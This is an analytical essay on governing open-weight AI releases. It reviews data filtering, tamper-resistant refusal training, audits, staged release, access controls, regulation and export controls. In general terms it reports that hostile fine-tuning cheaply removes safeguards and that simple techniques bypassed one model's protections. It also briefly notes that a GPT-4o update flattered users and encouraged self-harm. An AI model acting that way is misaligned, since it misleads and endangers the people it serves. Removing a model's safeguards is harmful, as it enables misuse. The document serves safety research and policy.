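Developers can reduce the risk from a model by keeping dangerous material out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. A simple program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small AI model to review flagged documents in the final stage and keep the harmless ones. This review took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

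The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of threat-related knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology papers. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

The protection has limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. The models were also small, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps are not many for anyone who already knows how to fine-tune a model. They think good data may be harder to get, since the fairly harmless research data and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. Maiwald, McNeill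 and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the safeguard would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data.

Some models used by biologists learn from protein sequences instead of text. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of such models, which had between 8 million and 3 billion weights. Filtering had more effect on larger models. As model size increased, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. However, fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80, even in the largest model.

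Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review of the field by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), concludes that removing a whole scientific domain gives more durable protection than removing a narrow topic or trying to prevent a habit such as abusive language. The review also reports that filtering did not work when OpenAI's researchers tried it on gpt-oss. Whether filtering can limit hacking is an open question, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

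Filtering directly lowers the harm of each release. If every developer filtered and this halved the risk each model added, twenty models would fit within the limit instead of ten. But filtering does nothing about models that are already public. If an attacker needs only one capable model, one developer that doesn't filter can cancel most of the benefit of fourteen that do.

### Training safeguards that are hard to remove

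Developers can also train a finished model to keep refusing harmful requests after someone has modified it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had such defences, against nine types of tampering. It scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that left the model's general ability largely intact. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. One defence reduced the highest harmfulness score by 0.12, but the defended model scored 0.18 on a general knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 without the defence.

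Most of these models had no more than 8 billion weights, although limited trials on two much larger ones gave similar results. Even fine-tuning for harmless purposes weakened the safeguards. Hossain and colleagues studied refusals, not filtering, so their results don't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues also warn that researchers often report new defences surviving thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but independent testers have confirmed several hundred at most.

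Such training may lower the harm of a single release by deterring casual misusers. It does less to reduce the combined harm of many releases, because a misuser needs only one model whose safeguards have failed. If each of fifteen models had an independent 80% chance of keeping its safeguards for a year, the chance that all fifteen would keep them would be less than 4%.

A newer method stores dangerous skills in separate parts of the model, which the developer can leave out of the published version. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) demonstrates this on a model with 800 million weights, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language. One training run can produce both a restricted model for the public and a fuller one for trusted users. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a model thousands of times larger.

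### Testing modified models and outside audit

Because none of these safeguards is permanent, a developer needs to know how dangerous its model would be without them. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for misuse as a test before release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 does require tests with the company's filters off.

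*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that developers specify which attacker they have in mind before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan in advance. Developers would describe the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Concordia AI and Z.ai add that attackers can help one another. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it, and ordinary users can then misuse it without special skill.

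Outside auditors can check a developer's tests. Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend giving auditors the weights and full access to the model's internal workings, because people who misuse the model can also modify it. The developer could also submit a *safety case*, a structured argument that links precise claims about safety to evidence. *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, recommends safety cases, which AISI uses.

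Tests and audits prevent harm only if a bad result can stop the release. They usually cover one model, so they reduce the harm from that one release. An auditor that saw several developers' models before publication could also check whether they would be dangerous in combination, or warn a developer that its model would be the eleventh of its kind.

### Staged release and verified users

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own servers and publishes the weights later, so it can withdraw the model if early use reveals problems. Casper and colleagues give the example of an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, that OpenAI released in April 2025. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier one. It could not have done the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people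 were downloading more than three million times a month.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested it in controlled settings, then more people gained access, including through the API, and then Z.ai published the weights. The following month, Anthropic found that simple techniques could still get past the model's safeguards. A trial on the company's servers can reveal accidental flaws, but people who intend to modify the model can wait for the weights.

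Delaying a release postpones its harm. It could also reduce the harm from many releases if the developer announced its release date at the start of the trial, because rivals would have time to cancel their own releases and defenders would have time to prepare.

Some models may be too dangerous to publish but useful to researchers. *Beyond the Binary* proposes letting only verified researchers download them, as UK Biobank does with medical data, or letting people experiment with them in a *sandbox*, a controlled environment where users don't receive the weights. For closed models, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests a filtered version for the public and a full one for trusted users. These arrangements keep many of the research benefits, but they don't help people who can't safely identify themselves, such as dissidents.

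Restricting who can download a model lowers the harm of one release as long as nobody leaks the weights. But the more developers release models this way, the more likely it is that at least one model leaks. If a developer gives its model to 1,000 people, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 10%. If ten developers do this with different people, the chance that at least one model leaks is about 63%. In principle, encryption could let people run a model without being able to copy it in usable form. But Casper and colleagues report that current methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, far smaller than any frontier model.

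### Preparing defences first

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested a dangerous sequence. The check works whichever AI model the customer used, even if that model was published years ago or its developer ignores the rules. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter checks of this kind, along with stronger cybersecurity for power grids and nuclear plants. *Beyond the Binary* also recommends national teams to detect AI-assisted attacks and joint exercises to rehearse the response.

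Of all the measures discussed here, preparing defences does the most to lower the harm of many releases. If it halved the risk from every public model, twice as many models could be released for the same total risk. However, neither publication measures how much harm its proposals would prevent, and some defences can't cover many models at once. The website that needs a separate forgery detector for each model would still fall behind as the number of models grew. Preparation also takes time, so it works well with delayed release if somebody uses the delay to prepare.

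### Two tiered schemes

*Beyond the Binary* (February 2026) and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) both combine several of these measures. They would allow more openness for safer models than for dangerous ones, but they differ on who decides.

*Beyond the Binary* proposes that government safety institutes lead the work on thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Developers would then decide on each release by those standards, using evidence from tests against specific threats and from safety cases. They would publish most models openly, restrict some dangerous but scientifically useful ones to verified users, and withhold any they couldn't release safely. But the scheme doesn't define its tiers precisely, and a developer could ignore the standards unless a government made them binding.

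Concordia AI and Z.ai divide models into three zones, and the developer decides where its model belongs.

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if someone modifies the model | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further safeguards | Releases in stages or restricts access |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspends the release |

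They ask for more specific evidence than *Beyond the Binary* does, including tests of deliberately modified models, audits with full access and a comparison with existing models. The developer must also consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could cope. However, a company that wants to publish has an incentive to choose the green zone. Z.ai is such a company, and the framework presents Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release.

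Neither scheme sets a limit on total risk. *Beyond the Binary* doesn't discuss cumulative risk. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai has one passage on it, which repeats the warning that small increases can compound and asks developers to review their thresholds periodically. The framework also considers how well society can cope, which could partly fill this gap, because a developer could move an otherwise green model to yellow if earlier releases had already overstretched defenders. But it recommends lighter checks for models well below the frontier, so ten comparable models of that kind might all pass without anyone considering their combined effect.

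### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. These developers must evaluate their models, test them against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack, even if they publish the weights under an open licence. A company that significantly changes a published model's capabilities or risk becomes responsible for the modified version. The voluntary Code of Practice, which is one way to comply, encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model, because published weights are difficult to monitor.

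*Beyond the Binary* reviewed the law in July 2025 and found that the United States had no enforceable federal framework specifically for open-weight models. The compulsory safety tests that Amodei called for a year later were still only a proposal. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring frontier developers to disclose how they govern and reduce risk, but it mainly requires transparency and doesn't prescribe particular technical safeguards.

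China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. They mainly concern content, intellectual property and users' rights, with less emphasis on testing for unexpected abilities. A national standards committee, TC260, recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, warn users of risks and specify prohibited uses.

A developer could comply with all these rules and still publish the eleventh model, because none of them limits the number of comparable releases.

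### What export controls can and cannot do

Export controls let a government require a licence before a company sends certain goods or technology abroad. In January 2025, the US government issued a rule extending them to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule did not cover open-weight models, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. The government withdrew the rule that May.

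On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The next day, Z.ai published GLM-5.2. Lawfare reports that this order was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of chips. The order's legal basis is also uncertain. Harvard Law Review considers it unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner sends its model a question and receives an answer.

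Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if governments apply them at the right points. Controls on chips and chipmaking equipment can slow foreign developers, leaving fewer comparable models that anyone could publish. They can't recall published weights or stop a developer from publishing a model it has already trained abroad. Just Security also accepts that export controls may gain time, but considers them unlikely to succeed when developers around the world can build on open weights.

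### What a developer can do alone

A developer acting alone can do most of what the first standard requires. It can filter its training data, test modified versions of the model, give auditors full access, and withhold the model if the results are bad. It can meet the second standard by comparing its model with those already public, and it can announce its release date early so that other developers can take its model into account.

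The third and fourth standards depend on other developers' plans. If every developer holds back for fear of exceeding the limit, they will release fewer models than they safely could. To avoid this, they need a shared test of which models are comparable, a way to choose who goes ahead, and conditional commitments or a law to make the others hold back.

Some conditions are beyond any developer's control. Governments would have to set the total limit and make DNA companies screen their orders. Without government action, a developer could take every available precaution and still publish the eleventh model believing it was the tenth, because a rival it didn't know about had published just before it.
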